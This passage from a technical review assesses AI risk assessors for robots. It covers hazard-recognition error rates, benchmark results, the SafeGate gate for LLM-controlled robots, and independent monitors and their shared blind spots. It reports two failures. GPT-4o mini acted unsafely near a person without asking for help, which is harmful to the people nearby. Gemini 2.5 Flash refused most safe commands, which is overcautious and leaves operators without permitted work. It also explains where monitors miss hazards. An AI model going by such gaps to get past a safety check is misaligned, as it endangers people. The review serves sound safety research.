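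A separate evaluation on 196 images gave a lower accuracy of 82.1%. The system missed 15 of 97 anomalies and raised 20 false alarms on 99 normal images. About half of the images in this test showed an anomaly, far more than a robot would normally encounter. If only one image in 1,000 showed an anomaly and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 240 would be real. A robot that took a picture every five seconds would raise about 145 false alarms an hour.

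The system was also slow. Responses in the 125 trials took 6 seconds on average and up to 25 seconds, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second would typically travel 12 metres before it got an answer. This may be fast enough to report a spill in the next corridor, but not to avoid a person. When the robot drove itself, it averaged 18 sudden stops with the system and 21 without it. Each average comes from only four runs, so this is weak evidence that the system helped.

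Recognising a hazard is also only part of the task. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models on 23 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as watering a plant beside a power strip, with 100 attempts at each. The best two models named the right category of hazard, or correctly reported none, 68% of the time.

In one task the robot had to cut fruit near a person. GPT-4o mini recognised the danger to the person in all 100 attempts but never asked for help, and every attempt ended unsafely. The larger GPT-4o also recognised it every time, asked for help in 88 attempts and finished safely in 80. In a version of the watering task, GPT-4o mini always recognised the electrical hazard, but in 52 attempts its first plan had the robot put the power strip down somewhere else without picking it up, and all 52 failed the safety check.

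Hazard-free versions of the tasks served as a baseline. When the watering can was easy to grasp and there was no power strip, all five models succeeded every time. With a power strip nearby, they finished safely in 0% to 73% of attempts. All five models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. Zhang and colleagues also ran some sequences on two real robot arms, but as illustrations, not to measure error rates.

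### A language model with a fixed gate

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that uses a language model to look for hazards but not to decide what to do about them. The model examines a spoken or written command for physical, psychological, operational and later consequences. The analysis starts with the command alone, then considers the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. A further step matches each hazard to a human-written template that specifies how to prevent it.

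A gate then applies fixed rules to the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It prompts a person for input if important information is missing or if no template fits the hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command, and the software turns the templates into conditions, checks the robot's plan against them and stops the robot if it violates one.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two systems that check plans against constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models that made the whole decision themselves. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o. The benchmark had 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous:

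| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot ask |

This result strongly supports separating the search for hazards from the decision. The same language model authorised far more safe commands inside SafeGate than alone, without authorising any of the 100 unsafe ones. But SafeGate asked a question on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, where asking was supposed to be the correct response. A robot told to bring "the bottle" from the fridge should usually find out which bottle. Obi and colleagues also created both SafeGate and the benchmark, which may favour their system.

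In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous commands, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. Every command in this test was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well. Obi and colleagues also used a real robot and report that the templates and the monitoring worked, but they give no error rates.

### Does the assessor share the planner's blind spots?

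The most serious objection to all these systems is that the software that assesses risk usually relies on the same sensors and perception software as the planner. If the perception software fails to detect a person, the planner drives towards them and the assessor reports a low risk. Ertle and colleagues assume that all the underlying processes work without faults and that the robot's picture of its relevant surroundings is complete, and they acknowledge that neither assumption is trivial. Wolf also notes that dynamic risk management depends on uncertain perception.

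In the Tempe accident, when the Uber software recorded a bicycle travelling along the next lane, an assessor using that record would have predicted no collision. In the San Francisco accident, the Cruise software recorded a side impact and nobody under the car, so an assessor might well have ranked pulling over as less risky than blocking the lane.

Ertle suggests running redundant copies of the assessor, possibly built with different compilers, and having a voting program compare their answers. This would catch some computing errors, but copies that use the same perception and safety principles will all make the same mistake about cleaning solvent.

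A better reply is to add an independent monitor with simpler rules. Ertle describes an early example, the "safety bag" that Klein designed in 1991 for moving rolling stock around a railway station. One program proposed routes, and a second checked them against the station's safety regulations and could veto them. Fox and Das later criticised the safety bag because it didn't include the reasons for its rules, so it could not detect when a rule was inappropriate. They wanted a "guardian agent" that could apply general safety rules in any field. Such a monitor would be more flexible but harder to check.

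A monitor with simple rules can still miss hazards if its information comes from the planner. SafeGate's gate is simple and strict, but it covers only the hazards the language model lists. If the model lists no hazards and no missing information, the gate authorises the command. A gate could require positive evidence of safety before every action, but it would refuse many harmless commands, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it authorised only 12% of the safe ones.

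Separate sensors make a larger difference. Suppose a robot's main software misses one person in 1,000 and a monitor misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss the person in one encounter in 100,000. If a tenth of the main software's misses come from something that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into both cameras, both miss the person in about one in 9,200. If the monitor relies on the main software's list of objects, it can't catch these misses, and the rate stays at one in 1,000.

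The same two accidents also provide the best support for independent monitors. Volvo's emergency braking would have had a good chance of preventing the death in Tempe if Uber had left it on, and a check on wheel rotation ended the dragging in San Francisco. Neither system needed to understand the situation the way Wardziński wanted.

But a simple monitor can detect only dangers that have a simple sign. A bumper detects contact and a barcode scanner detects the wrong box, but no equally simple device detects that a robot is about to leave a bucket where a blind person will walk. Monitors also bring back the fixed limits that dynamic risk assessment was meant to relax. So they are a good answer to the objection for collisions and a few known mistakes, but a weak one for the unusual hazards that led researchers to turn to language models.

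### How could anyone certify the assessor?

An assessor that decides how fast a robot may drive near people is critical to safety, so someone has to show that it works. In *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler (2020) considers structured safety arguments promising, and they are already a core idea in standards such as UL 4600. But Adler says it is still unclear how to certify that a machine will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

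Part of the problem is ordinary engineering errors, which engineers can find by checking each risk formula over its whole range. For example, Ertle's published formula for plastic near a hot plate gives a risk of about −0.2 at 10 centimetres, where the estimates behind it give about 0.01, probably because the printed coefficients are rounded. A planner that used the printed formula to minimise total risk would favour the space beside the hot plate, because the negative value lowers the total.

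Engineers can check fixed decision rules just as thoroughly. For SafeGate, an engineer could prove that the gate never authorises a command once the language model has listed a severe hazard and marked it as unpreventable, but no such proof is available that the model will list the hazard. Ertle and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own safety principles, arguing that if complete knowledge is impossible, evidence of safety can only come from experience.

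If a system lets through none of 100 unsafe commands, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule. Showing that it misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000 would take 3,000 varied hazards without a miss, and the company might have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the language model. This would be even harder to show if the system learned during operation. Ertle regards such learning as questionable for safety, although it could help with hazards that the designers missed.

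The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the assessor is allowed to do. Suppose fixed limits already keep a robot acceptably safe, and the assessor can only slow the robot or reroute it. If the assessor misses a hazard, the fixed limits still apply, so certifiers mainly have to check that its interventions don't cause harm, as a sudden stop in front of somebody could. Language models could be useful in this role now, even with the error rates reported so far, if people can tolerate the false alarms.

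If the assessor may relax a limit, its mistakes can reduce the safety margin. For example, if it judges that a patient will stay seated, it might let a robot come within 2 metres instead of the 4.25 metres that the earlier formula required for a person who might approach. A wrong judgement would then remove more than half of the margin, so the judgement needs evidence as good as the evidence for the brakes.

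Most of the promised gain in performance comes from relaxing limits in this way. In the LOPAAS project, Fraunhofer IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York want to make autonomous vehicles drive faster and more safely. They set out to develop a reference design with several layers of protection and the safety arguments for it, and to feed the results into standards. A layered design can limit the damage from a wrong judgement, for instance by setting a fixed minimum below which the assessor cannot shorten a distance. The robot could then get closer to the seated patient than a worst-case rule would allow, but somebody would still have to choose that minimum before the robot entered the room.
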